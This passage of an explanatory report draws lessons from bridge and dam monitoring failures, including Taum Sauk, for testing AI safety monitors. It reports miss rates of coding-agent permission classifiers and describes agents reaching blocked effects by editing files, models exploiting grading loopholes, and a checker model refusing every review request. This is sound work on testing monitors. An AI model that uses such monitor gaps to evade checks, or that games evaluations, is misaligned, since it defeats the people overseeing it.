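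The Gemini probes show a similar trade-off on long prompts. The probe that caught every long attack also flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts, while the one that flagged no harmless prompts missed 88 percent of the attacks. Taking the highest average score over ten tokens did much better on both counts without training on long prompts. Taking the maximum can reveal a short harmful passage anywhere in a long text, and averaging over ten tokens makes a single odd token less likely to cause a false alarm.

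## Keeping the monitor itself reliable

Correcting for weather or traffic works only if the monitor still measures what it did when engineers calibrated it. Over the years, sensors drift, wires break and staff change the software. If the monitor stops working altogether, people can mistake the lack of alarms for a sign that nothing is wrong.

### How faults appear in a record

In *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring*, Marafini, Zini and colleagues (2026) simulated three years of hourly measurements on a steel beam and added seven common sensor faults to some of them. They mention loosened mountings but did not simulate them. The table also includes lost power, and its last column is inferred.

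| Fault | What appears in the record | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Readings move gradually away from the true value | Settlement or slow damage |
| Offset | Readings are too high or too low by a constant amount | A slipped bearing |
| Wrong gain | Readings are too large or too small by a constant factor | Heavier or lighter traffic |
| Noise | Readings scatter more | Stronger wind |
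| Spike | One reading is very large | An impact |
| Detached cable | A wave dies away quickly | An impact |
| Missing data | The record has a gap | A quiet period, if software fills the gap with zeros |
| Loosened mounting | Vibrations change in size and frequency | Lost stiffness |
| Lost power | Every sensor on one recording unit stops at once | A quiet period |

A sensor fault can corrupt one feature of the data and leave another intact. An offset adds a constant to the vibration signal, and a wrong gain multiplies the signal by a constant. Neither changes the frequency of the vibration, so engineers could still measure the bridge's natural frequencies correctly. The same offset in a displacement sensor would make the deck seem to have moved.

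### What breaks in long-running programmes

In *Lessons Learned from Six Different Structural Health Monitoring Systems on Highway Bridges*, Peiris, Sun and Harik (2018) give an unusually frank account of their own systems in Kentucky.

| Bridge | What the system watched | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-64 over US 60 | Trucks hitting the girders | 2005–2011 | Never went into operation |
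| US 41 over the Ohio River | Barges hitting the piers | 2006–2015 | Unreliable data connection; no money for upgrades |
| I-65 in Louisville | Cracks in concrete girders | 2004–2009 | Helped engineers choose a cheaper repair |
| KY 100 over Trammel Creek | Pressure under the foundations | From 2011 | Two pressure sensors failed during construction; the rest were enough |
| I-24 over the Tennessee River | Movement caused by heat | 2000–2017 | Long gaps in the data; little success |
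| I-275 over the Ohio River | Growth of one crack | From 2012 | Still working in 2018 |

Three of the six systems did what their designers wanted. Most of the trouble in the others came from the equipment supporting the sensors. On I-64, vandals destroyed the data recorder and lightning later destroyed its replacement. Each time, the system stood idle while the researchers looked for money to buy a new one. On US 41, the data connection became unreliable after the mobile network provider changed.

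The I-24 system had 28 instruments. The researchers could not drill or weld the steel, so they attached the tilt sensors with glue, which proved unreliable. The bridge was 400 km from their offices, and every repair required a lane closure. Maintenance crews also replaced two expansion joints without telling them. The I-275 system has only one crack gauge and one thermometer. Peiris and colleagues conclude that small systems with a narrow purpose gave the best return. Six bridges are too few to establish this, and the small systems were also used to answer easier questions.

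*Structural Health Monitoring of Two Signature Movable Bridges* (Dubbs, 2016) reviews five years of monitoring on a lift bridge and a bascule bridge in the northeastern United States. Strain gauges with thin ribbon wires fared worst, because the wires pulled out after about three years. Vibrating-wire sensors, which measure strain through the pitch of a taut wire, were the most reliable, though Dubbs gives no survival rates.

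The share of sensors still working is a poor measure of whether the whole monitor works. About 90 percent of the sensors on the Minneapolis replacement bridge kept working for ten years, but a software bug stopped the monitoring system from sending an alert.

Upkeep also needs a budget. The West Virginia Department of Transportation's *West Virginia Structural Health Monitoring Project Implementation Report* (2025) describes 57 wireless sensors on one bridge, with batteries expected to last up to eight years. Even if the batteries last that long, someone will have to replace them several times during the bridge's life. Kentucky now sets aside money every year to maintain its long-term monitoring systems.

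### How the Taum Sauk level sensors went wrong

Taum Sauk is a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway, so the pumps had to stop before it overflowed. On 14 December 2005 they stopped too late, and water poured over the wall and washed away part of the rockfill dam beneath it. About 5.4 million cubic metres escaped within 25 minutes, destroying the home of a state park superintendent.

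The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant, sent a team to investigate. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) describes two separate problems: the level sensors read too low, and the backup did not stop the pumps. An independent panel of Hendron, Ehasz and Paul also examined the failure in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006).

The main sensors measured water pressure from inside plastic pipes near the bottom of the reservoir. Software converted the pressure to a depth and added the sensor's height:

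water level = assumed height of sensor + depth of water above it

If a pipe shifts and lifts the sensor by one foot, the depth of water above it falls by one foot. The software still uses the old height, so it reports a water level one foot too low.

1. **Autumn 2004.** AmerenUE, the plant's owner, lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane and installed new sensors. The old instruments had been bolted to the concrete. The company did not want bolts to pierce the liner, so it left the new pipes without a firm anchor.
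2. **25 September 2005.** Wind from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. The reservoir was about 0.4 feet from the top of the wall at the time.
3. **27 September.** Staff compared the sensor readings with the visible water level and added 0.4 feet to the readings in software. They also stopped using one of the three sensors, which disagreed with the other two.
4. **Early October.** Staff discovered that the pipes had come loose and that the readings were too low. As a precaution, they lowered the automatic shutdown level by two feet.
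5. **13 December.** The readings were now about 4.2 feet too low.
6. **14 December.** An operator stopped the last pump at 5:15 in the morning, when the display showed a level just below the automatic shutdown point. The water was already flowing over the wall.

Staff had correctly concluded that the sensors were wrong, but they applied fixed corrections to an error that was growing. The new shutdown level was three feet below the lowest point of the wall, so it could protect the dam only while the error stayed below three feet. Staff also left the faulty sensors in control of the pumps.

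The data contained other warnings. On 11 December the displayed level rose by only 0.17 feet in 20 minutes of pumping, when even one pump would normally have raised it by more than a foot. The software recorded this but had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise. On 13 December a separate pressure gauge at the power station implied a level 4.2 feet above the reservoir sensors' reading. That gauge was less precise, and its readings had differed from theirs in warm weather. But the two had agreed closely the previous winter, so a gap this large in December deserved investigation.

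### A backup that could not act in time

The reservoir also had two backup probes near the top of the wall, meant to stop the pumps if water touched them. AmerenUE told investigators that it had tested the probes in 2004 by checking their circuits and immersing them in water. At that time, either probe could stop the pumps.

False alarms, apparently from waves, had stopped the plant several times, so the company then changed the system to shut it down only when both probes had been wet for a full minute. The change applied the two remedies for false alarms discussed earlier, agreement between checks and repeated readings. Someone also raised the probes.

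| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---:|
| Lower probe, as installed in 2004 | 1.0 ft below |
| Upper probe, as installed in 2004 | 0.8 ft below |
| Lower probe, as found after the failure | 0.4 ft above |
| Upper probe, as found after the failure | 0.7 ft above |
| Displayed water level when the last pump stopped | 3.3 ft below |
| Estimated true water level at that time | 0.7 ft above |

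A St. Louis Public Radio report, *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), cites a police finding that water never touched the probes. FERC estimates that water did reach the lower probe. That probe could not trigger an alarm or a log entry by itself, so the plant's records don't show whether water reached it. Both probes worked when investigators tested them afterwards.

The probes' heights mattered most. At their original heights, the probes would have stopped the last pump with the water about nine inches below the lowest point of the wall, even under the new rules. At the raised heights, the original rule would have stopped it only after water had begun to flow over the wall. The one-minute delay alone would have added less than an inch of water with one pump running.

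It is less clear when and why the probes moved. According to the Southeast Missourian, a state investigation concluded that a plant manager and a contractor had moved them a year before the collapse. Hendron and colleagues leave the question open. The wall had settled unevenly and was a foot higher next to the probes than at its lowest point. The raised probes were therefore below the top of the wall beside them, which may have made the new position look safe.

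Requiring both probes to agree also undid the benefit of having two. If each probe independently fails to respond 5 percent of the time, the backup fails 0.25 percent of the time when either probe can trigger it and 9.75 percent when both must. But a mistake that affects both probes can defeat either rule, as at Taum Sauk, where both were too high.

A typing error had created another shared weakness. The program for one of the two pumps used the wrong name for the probes' signal, so it would not have responded to either probe. This made no difference on 14 December because that pump had already stopped.

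A backup is independent only if it still works when a fault disables the main system. The probes used a different physical principle from the level sensors, which helped. But the same organisation could alter both systems without a formal review, and FERC found that whoever changed the software decided how much to test it. A test with water at the lowest point of the wall would have revealed the problem.

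### Diagnosing an odd reading

Foden and Zuker suggest an order of checks that starts with those requiring the least travel. An engineer following their advice would check:

1. **Software**, including scripts that process the data and may mishandle unusual cases.
2. **Hardware**, such as failed sensors, loose mountings, frayed wires and power faults.
3. **Activity on site**, such as construction, vandalism, a closed lane or trains using a different track.
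4. **Other readings**, from neighbouring sensors and from the sensor's own history.
5. **The structure**, with a visit to the bridge.

This order saves effort but doesn't rank the causes by danger. Foden and Zuker advise keeping in mind throughout that the structure itself may have changed. When a reading would mean imminent collapse if true, the owner should restrict traffic before checking the software.

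Engineers can also get into the habit of blaming the sensor. Suppose 49 of every 50 unusual readings come from faulty equipment. Someone who always blames the equipment will be right 98 percent of the time and will miss every real problem. The researchers on the Musmeci Bridge could have missed the crack if they had dismissed their new sensor's readings. A safer rule is to blame a sensor only after finding a fault in it, such as a broken wire or a failed calibration test, and to treat the reading as unexplained until then.

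Neighbouring sensors can mislead too. AmerenUE in effect took a majority vote when it discarded the one level sensor that disagreed with the other two. This helps if sensors fail independently, but all three relied on the same loose pipework.

An AI developer could adapt the same sequence. After an unusual alert or an unusual lack of alerts, staff would check the monitor's software and log format, then find out whether anyone had updated the model or the monitor. They would also ask whether employees were running tests, a common cause of alerts at OpenAI. Next they would compare the result with other monitors and read the trajectory. As with bridges, a possible serious failure would justify pausing the agent before the diagnosis is complete.

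### Procedures for AI monitors

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines for monitoring AI systems in use. It also reviews public safety policies from 11 AI developers and finds that six explicitly describe monitoring their models' outputs. The comparison doesn't cover whether companies test or recalibrate the monitors. The table separates what infrastructure operators have done or recommended from what is only proposed or inferred for AI.

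| Procedure | Infrastructure | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when data stop arriving | Documented practice on Dubbs's two bridges | Inferred |
| Known test cases every day | Documented only as a one-off test at Taum Sauk | Inferred |
| Retest after any change | No formal procedure at Taum Sauk | Inferred |
| Version and change records | Foden and Zuker recommend a log of faults and replacements | Proposed by Sidhu and colleagues |
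| Scheduled recalibration | Foden and Zuker expect thresholds to need adjusting | Proposed by Sidhu and colleagues |

**Missing logs.** The system on Dubbs's bridges sends separate alerts for failed sensors, lost communications, power cuts and server failures. Foden and Zuker also recommend an alert when a sensor reports only zeros or invalid values, or has sent nothing for a set time. An AI developer could set the same alerts for monitor scores. They should run on a separate system, because a program that crashes, as one did in Minneapolis, can't report its own crash.

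Counting alerts is a poor substitute. If a working monitor raises λ alerts a day on average, independently of one another, the chance of none in *t* days is

*P*(no alerts) = e^(−λ*t*)

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or six to seven a day. At that rate, the chance of a day with no alerts is only about 0.1 percent, so such a day would be good evidence of a fault.

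A more reliable check compares the number of cases the monitor scored with an independent count of the cases that ran. This would catch a partial failure, such as an asynchronous probe that falls behind and discards readings. It could also have helped Anthropic when the agent searching its test records missed some of the runs.

**Known test cases.** Each day, a developer could send a few harmless and harmful examples with known answers through the whole system, from the log to the person who receives the alert, much like dipping the Taum Sauk probes in water. An activation probe should give the same text almost the same score every day, so even a small change would be worth investigating. An LLM monitor may vary more between runs and would need a wider tolerance. Passing the test shows that the monitor is still connected and recognises those examples, but not that it would recognise others.

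The typing error at Taum Sauk has a software equivalent. If an update renames a field in an agent's logs, a monitor could receive empty text and score every action as safe. Developers should therefore run the known cases after any change to the monitor, its instructions, the log format or the watched model, and have the results before the new version goes into use.

After developers retrain a model, a probe on its activations may need more than a new threshold. The probe's weights pick out one direction in those activations, and retraining can move the same information to a different direction.

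Consider a model with only two activations and a probe with weights (1, 0). A harmful prompt gives activations (3, 0) and a harmless one (0, 3), so their scores are 3 and 0, and a threshold of 1.5 separates them. If retraining rotates all the activations clockwise by an angle θ, the harmful prompt scores 3 cos θ and the harmless one 3 sin θ.

| Rotation | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---:|---:|---:|
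| 0° | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 30° | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 45° | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 2.6 |

After a rotation of 30 degrees, a higher threshold would still separate the prompts. At 60 degrees the harmless prompt scores higher than the other, so no threshold would help. The model still distinguishes the two prompts as clearly as before. The remedy is to run the same labelled prompts through the new model, collect the activations and refit the probe's weights to them. A tilt sensor that has turned on its mounting has a similar problem, since correcting its zero point won't make it measure the right direction again.

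Real models have thousands of activations, and retraining changes them in more complicated ways. A small update may leave a probe usable, so the developer should test it before refitting. The developer also needs to test whether training has changed what the model reveals, a separate problem that refitting may not solve.

**Version records.** Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging the model version and settings with each monitored interaction, and keeping dated records of updates, safeguard changes and approvals. At Taum Sauk, the software subtracted 9.38 feet from one level sensor's readings and 2.4 feet from another's. Hendron and colleagues point out that the calibration report gives no reason for either correction. They compared the corrections with the errors measured after the failure and found that both were about 1.5 feet too large for sensors at their design height. An AI developer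 could likewise find a threshold in old code with no record of why it was chosen.

**Scheduled recalibration.** Sidhu and colleagues suggest recalibrating at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in use. They want developers to log and validate each decision. A fixed schedule can catch slow drift that no single event would reveal. But recalibrating only on recent data could hide that drift, just as refitting a bridge's baseline every month could hide gradual damage. Keeping the old test cases and comparing scores across several recalibrations would reduce that risk. If the threshold keeps moving in the same direction, staff should look for the cause before changing the threshold again.

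## Testing a monitor when real failures are rare

By running the same known cases every day, a developer can check whether a monitor still works, but not what share of real failures it would miss. Measuring that share requires a supply of failures, which most bridges never provide. AI agents provide few confirmed failures.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Suppose a bridge suffers serious damage once a century on average, and its monitor catches a share *d* of such damage. The chance of no true alarm in *t* years is

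*P*(no true alarm) = e^(−0.01*dt*)

If a bridge has about a 10 percent chance of failing within ten years, a perfect monitor has about a 90 percent chance of staying silent for that whole period, and a monitor that catches nothing has a 100 percent chance. An engineer who initially thought it equally likely that they had either monitor would, after ten silent years, put the probability of having the useless one at only about 52 percent. Readings from a healthy bridge can establish how often a monitor raises false alarms, but they can't show how often it misses real failures, however many are collected.

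Reviewing unflagged cases at random finds few missed failures. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 17 percent of those, it misses 17 dangerous actions in every million. A reviewer would have to read about 590,000 unflagged actions to find ten of them. Engineers and AI developers therefore rely on seeded tests, in which they introduce a failure on purpose and check whether the monitor detects it.

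### Four cuts in a condemned bridge

The Interstate 40 bridges over the Rio Grande in Albuquerque were due for demolition in the summer of 1993. According to *Finite element analysis of the I-40 bridge over the Rio Grande*, this allowed researchers to damage the structure. The test was valuable because of the bridges' design. ISHMII, an international society for structural health monitoring, counts more than 2,500 similar American bridges from the 1960s and 1970s. These bridges typically had only two steel girders to carry the load, and engineers assumed that the failure of either would bring the bridge down.

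The researchers cut one girder at midspan in four stages, which *I-40 Bridges Over The Rio Grande In Albuquerque, New Mexico* describes:

1. a two-foot cut in the web, the girder's vertical plate
2. a six-foot cut from the centre of the web down to the bottom flange
3. the same cut, extended through half of the bottom flange
4. the same cut, extended through the whole flange

*Vibration testing of the I-40 bridge* (1994) reports that conventional vibration analysis found changes in the bridge's overall dynamic properties only after the last cut, which left the lower half of one of the two girders severed. An owner relying on that analysis would have missed a six-foot cut in a girder whose failure could destroy the bridge.

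The four stages were successive versions of one cut in one place, so they are a single case of growing damage, and detecting one of them does not imply a detection rate of one in four. They show roughly how large that damage had to become before this method registered it, but very little about other places or other bridges.

### Iowa's sacrificial specimens

Few researchers get a condemned bridge that they can damage on purpose. In *An Experimental Validation of a Statistical-Based Damage Detection Approach*, Phares, Wipf and colleagues (2011) tested an algorithm on an Iowa bridge that carries US Highway 30. Because they could not damage the bridge, they built two steel specimens that imitated a part of it prone to fatigue cracks, and mounted them on the bridge so that passing trucks would strain them too. Traffic would have taken too long to crack the specimens, so they used a rotary shaker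 to do it.

For each pair of sensors, the algorithm predicted the strain at one from the strain at the other as a heavy truck crossed. It then added up each sensor's prediction errors over all its pairs and raised an alarm if the total was more than three standard deviations from its average on the undamaged structure. If the totals are normally distributed, one crosses that threshold on an undamaged structure about 0.3 percent of the time, which was the target false alarm rate.

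The algorithm found the cracks. On the second specimen, every data point from the nearest sensor fell outside the limits at crack lengths of 32, 38 and 44 mm. But sensors far from the damage also raised many alarms, which Phares and colleagues traced to violated assumptions. For example, the data did not follow a normal distribution, so the false-alarm rate differed from the one the limits were set to give. Using sums also caused alarms in the wrong places, because a crack beside one sensor distorts the predictions for every pair that includes it, and so changes the totals for sensors far from the crack. Some of the "false" alarms were therefore responses to real damage elsewhere. They would mislead an inspector trying to locate the crack, but not an owner who only wanted to know whether there was one.

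A follow-up, *Integration of Bridge Damage Detection Concepts and Components* (Phares, Greimann and Choi, 2013), compared four methods on data from the second specimen. The table shows two of them. Each alarm refers to a group of ten trucks.

| | Average strain | Improved comparison of sensor pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarms at the nearest sensor, 32 mm crack | 62 | 63 |
| Alarms at the nearest sensor, 38 mm crack | 55 | 55 |
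| Alarms at the nearest sensor, 44 mm crack | 2 | 79 |
| False alarm rates at six sensors on the bridge itself | 0–1.9% | 0.4–11.3% |

The first method nearly stopped raising alarms when the crack was longest, although that period contained more than 90 groups of trucks. Perhaps the growing crack changed the path of the load so that the strain at the sensor moved back towards its old value. Testing only at a crack length of 32 mm would have made the method look reliable for longer cracks too.

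The 11.3 percent came from a sensor in one region of the south girder where several methods raised many false alarms. The researchers had that region inspected and found a small mark, of unknown depth, that looked like a fatigue crack. If it is a crack, some of the alarms counted as false were correct. Leaving out the region's data lowered the false alarm rate for three of the four methods, but reaching 0.3 percent while still detecting most damage remained a goal for future research. A seeded test gives a trustworthy false alarm rate only if the rest of the structure is sound.

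### Probability of detection

Because small damage is harder to find than large damage, a single miss rate can mislead. Aircraft inspectors use a probability of detection (POD) curve instead, which gives the chance of detecting a crack of each length. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, start from the usual model, in which the signal rises in a straight line with crack length *a* and scatters around that line with standard deviation σ. If β₀ and β₁ are the line's intercept and slope and *T* is the threshold, then

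POD(*a*) = 1 − Φ((*T* − β₀ − β₁*a*) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the curve depends on the threshold, two systems' curves are comparable only at the same false alarm rate.

Engineers often reduce the curve to one number, *a*₉₀, the crack length that the system detects 90 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on this length, written *a*₉₀/₉₅, allows for the limited number of cracks in the test. An American military handbook recommends at least 40 targets, such as cracks, each inspected once.

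An installed sensor stays in one place and takes hundreds of readings of the same crack as the crack grows. These readings are not independent, because cracks of equal length can produce very different signals, so a thousand readings of 13 cracks are still a sample of 13. The simpler of Xia and colleagues' two solutions keeps only the length of each crack when the system first detected it.

In one case study, sensors on a beam resembling a helicopter frame detected 13 cracks at lengths between 4.35 and 6.50 mm, with a mean of 5.43 mm and a standard deviation of 0.68 mm. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, *a*₉₀ is about 6.3 mm and *a*₉₀/₉₅ is about 6.9 mm. With 40 cracks and the same mean and spread, *a*₉₀/₉₅ would fall to about 6.6 mm.

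The test also has to include whatever will vary in service, such as temperature, the glue under each sensor and the sensor's age. Xia and colleagues want the curve to be as valid after ten years of use as on the day of installation. Engineers can't grow 40 cracks in a working bridge to check this. The model also doesn't fit a method that responds less to a longer crack, like the first one in the Iowa table.

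Cracks can be graded by length, but an AI agent's misbehaviour needs another measure. A developer could grade seeded failures by how plainly the user had ruled out the action, for instance, and plot the share detected at each grade. Repeated runs of one scenario would resemble repeated readings of one crack.

### What small samples allow

Auto mode's reported miss rate of 17 percent for real dangerous actions rests on 52 cases, which corresponds to nine misses. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95 percent interval (Wilson's) is

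(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Nine misses in 52 cases is a miss rate of 17 percent, but the confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, so the true rate could be about half the reported rate or nearly twice as high. Auto mode missed 5.7 percent of the 1,000 simulated data thefts, and with that larger sample the interval is only 4 to 7 percent.

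These intervals account only for sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a monitor may also be more likely to miss. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first of auto mode's two checks, so auto mode may perform worse on new cases.

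When a test produces no misses, the formula that engineers and doctors often use is the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

so 60 cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5 percent, and 300 cases with one of up to 1 percent.

The rule depends on what counts as a case. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode on 72 scenarios in which the agent reads material containing hostile instructions, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4 percent if the ten runs of a scenario always ended alike.

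This bound also applies to successful attacks, not to the monitor's misses. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, or less than one in 720. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's replay of past incidents had a similar weakness.

### Different tests, different miss rates

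Apollo Research's test of auto mode avoided that problem because every case contained an attack. The two-week pilot used three sets of attacks, covering data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures.

The fall in the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent combines the attacks that Apollo shared with Anthropic and a held-out set that Anthropic never saw. The held-out result is better evidence that the improvement applies to new attacks. If the original classifier missed 12 percent of that set too, halving those misses and losing 2 percent of the earlier detections would give a new rate of

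0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so we cannot calculate confidence intervals for any of these figures. It warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7 percent is not the miss rate on real traffic.

An independent test produced a far higher figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. They compared 253 actions with a reference answer that defined what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 81 percent (interval 74 to 87 percent) of the actions that exceeded those limits.

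Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never examined. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier still missed 70 percent of the bad ones and blocked 32 percent of the good ones.

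The other part of the difference comes from what counted as a failure. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that had already seemed wrong to someone. In the ambiguous requests, the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to the workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

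A November retest with the same requests supports this explanation. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports that Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. Of those 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker missed 8 percent, Codex's missed between 20 and 26 percent over two runs, and Qwen Code's missed 20 percent. False alarms also fell.

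So most of the original misses were failures to guess an unwritten rule. They still matter to a user whose colleague loses files, but the remedy is to state the rule or ask the user. A better classifier might make little difference. A bridge engineer would have a similar problem if someone judged her strain alarm against a load limit she was never given.

The retest also shows how much a monitor's verdicts can vary from one run to the next. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16. Replacing the checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut the misses to one, but only because the new model refused to answer all 197 requests for a second, more careful judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. If the test had left out these harmless actions, the broken monitor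 would have looked excellent.

The table lists the tests of auto mode, including a study in which auto mode judged clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic had prepared for an experiment with human reviewers.

| Test (2026) | Cases | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated data theft, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Real dangerous actions, March | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Ambiguous requests, April | 253 actions, good and bad | 81% | 74–87% |
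| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Apollo's attacks after improvements, August | Not reported | 7% | – |
| Ambiguous requests, November | 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Same actions with the rules stated, November | 24 | 8% | 2–26% |

Anthropic changed the classifier during the year, so the rows do not all come from the same monitor. Even so, the choice of test cases evidently matters far more than their number. Anyone quoting a miss rate for auto mode should specify which failures it covers.

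### One test for many monitors

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested different monitors on the same cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Their 3,010 examples come in pairs, one with misbehaviour and one without, for the same or a closely matched task. They asked 22 LLMs, mostly inexpensive ones, to distinguish between the two. Miss rates ranged from below 10 percent to about 70 percent. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, and the correlation between the two rates was −0.54.

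The models most easily detected open violations, such as compliance with a harmful request, but often missed answers that had been swayed by a hint in the prompt. Asking the monitor to quote evidence helped it catch more open violations. It also sharply increased false alarms on harmless answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour fell from 59 percent to zero, but it missed 86 percent of the coding cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in how its work was judged. After training on all 153,581 examples, the monitor missed 70 percent of unfamiliar loophole cases, up from 49 percent before any training. Good results on one kind of seeded failure are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch another kind.

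### How realistic the failures are

An artificial cut in a bridge's steel should affect stiffness in roughly the same way as a fatigue crack of the same size, because both interrupt the flow of force, although a real crack can close under compression and a wide cut cannot. ISHMII notes that the researchers on the I-40 bridge chose cuts that reproduced damage seen in the field. The Iowa cracks were real fatigue cracks under real traffic, but they were in a plate added to the bridge, and a shaker had grown them at 60 to 70 cycles a second.

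No comparable law connects synthetic misbehaviour with the real kind. Yang and colleagues obtained loophole cases by adding temptations to the prompt, and kept only those that two experts agreed on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes the borderline cases that are hardest for a monitor. Synthetic tests can be easier or harder than real cases. Auto mode missed fewer simulated thefts than real dangerous actions, so the simulation was easier. Apollo built its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, which should make them harder than most of the cases the classifier handles in use.

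Seeded testing carries over well to AI systems, and AI developers can do far more of it than bridge engineers can. They can produce a thousand cases for less than it costs to crack one steel plate, and run them without endangering anyone. But they lack a reason to believe that a monitor that detects seeded failures will also detect real ones. The best available substitute is to compare the monitor's results on seeded cases with its results on every confirmed real case, however few there are.

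### A test plan

Suppose a developer expects a monitor to miss about 15 percent of dangerous actions and to flag 0.4 percent of harmless ones. To measure a rate *p* to within ±*h*, the test needs roughly

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*²

cases. The plan below uses this formula, except where the table describes a comparison or a test with no misses.

| Part of the test | Distinct cases | What that number allows |
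|---|---:|---|
| Confirmed real failures | All of them, perhaps 50 | Miss rate to within about 10 percentage points |
| Seeded failures of each important kind | 200 | Miss rate to within 5 points |
| Seeded failures graded from blatant to subtle | 40 at each of five grades | A rough detection curve, within 15 points at each grade |
| Held-out failures kept by outsiders | 340 | An 80% chance of confirming an improvement from 12% to 7.8% |
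| Ordinary harmless actions | 15,000 | False alarm rate to within 0.1 points |
| Harmless actions that resemble failures | 200 | False alarm rate to within 7 points |
| Short retest after every change | 60 | If there are no misses, a miss rate below 5% on similar cases |

The figure of 340 applies if the developer tests the old and new versions on the same attacks. If the developer used a separate set for each version, each set would need about 770 attacks, because differences between the sets would obscure the improvement.

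Before testing, the developer should write down the rule for what counts as a failure and check that the monitor receives it. Cases that depend on an unstated rule belong in a separate group with their own miss rate. The developer should run each seeded case at least three times to see how much the verdicts vary, but count it as one case. Refusals and timeouts need their own column so nobody mistakes them for detections.

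The people labelling the cases should not know the monitor's results. When a case labelled harmless triggers repeated alarms, someone should examine it, as the Iowa researchers examined their girder, and correct the label if the alarms were right. Once developers have used a held-out case to improve the monitor, they should move that case to the retest set and ask the outsiders for a new one.

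## Getting people to act on alarms

Someone has to respond to a monitor's alarms unless the monitor can block an action or shut something down by itself. Bridge managers often don't respond. *The impact of monitoring on decision making* (Glisic, Adriaenssens and Zonta, 2012) observes that managers often rely on experience or common sense, more or less regardless of the instrument readings. *Value of information* (2014), by the same three researchers, adds that managers are wary of monitoring results and sometimes disregard them.

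### Discounting and neglect

Keeping a bridge open after an alarm can be the right decision. Suppose only 2 percent of a monitor's alarms are real, and closing the bridge makes sense only if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 16 percent, as in the Streicker example. The manager should then leave the bridge open and order an inspection. According to *Value of information*, managers weigh monitoring results against what they already believe about the bridge and how much they trust the system, which is roughly what Bayes' rule requires. Someone who knows only that a bridge stayed open after an alarm can't tell whether the manager was careless.

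A better test of whether a manager has discounted a weak alarm or neglected the monitor is whether stronger evidence would have changed her decision. If she discounted the alarm, she can name a reading that would make her close the bridge. She has neglected the monitor if she didn't look at the reading or would have done the same thing whatever it was.

Foden and Zuker describe how neglect can develop without anyone choosing it. Thresholds set too narrowly produce a long queue of alerts, the reviewer falls behind, and an urgent alert can sit unread. If twelve alerts arrive each day and the reviewer can check ten, the backlog reaches 60 after a month, and a new alert waits six days. A new monitoring system gets plenty of attention, but interest fades once the readings settle into a pattern, and short-staffed agencies move people to other work. Foden and Zuker recommend training several people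 on the system and keeping a minimum level of review.

Managers can also misjudge the evidence they do look at. In *Consequences of representativeness bias on SHM-based decision-making*, Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues examine how managers confuse a bridge's condition with its safety. Managers tend to repair visibly deteriorated bridges promptly, even if these can still carry their loads, and to put off strengthening bridges that look sound but were designed for lighter traffic.

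The researchers model this as a case of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how typical the evidence for it seems. For a visible condition *C*, one common measure is

*R* = *P*(*C* | unsafe) / *P*(*C* | safe)

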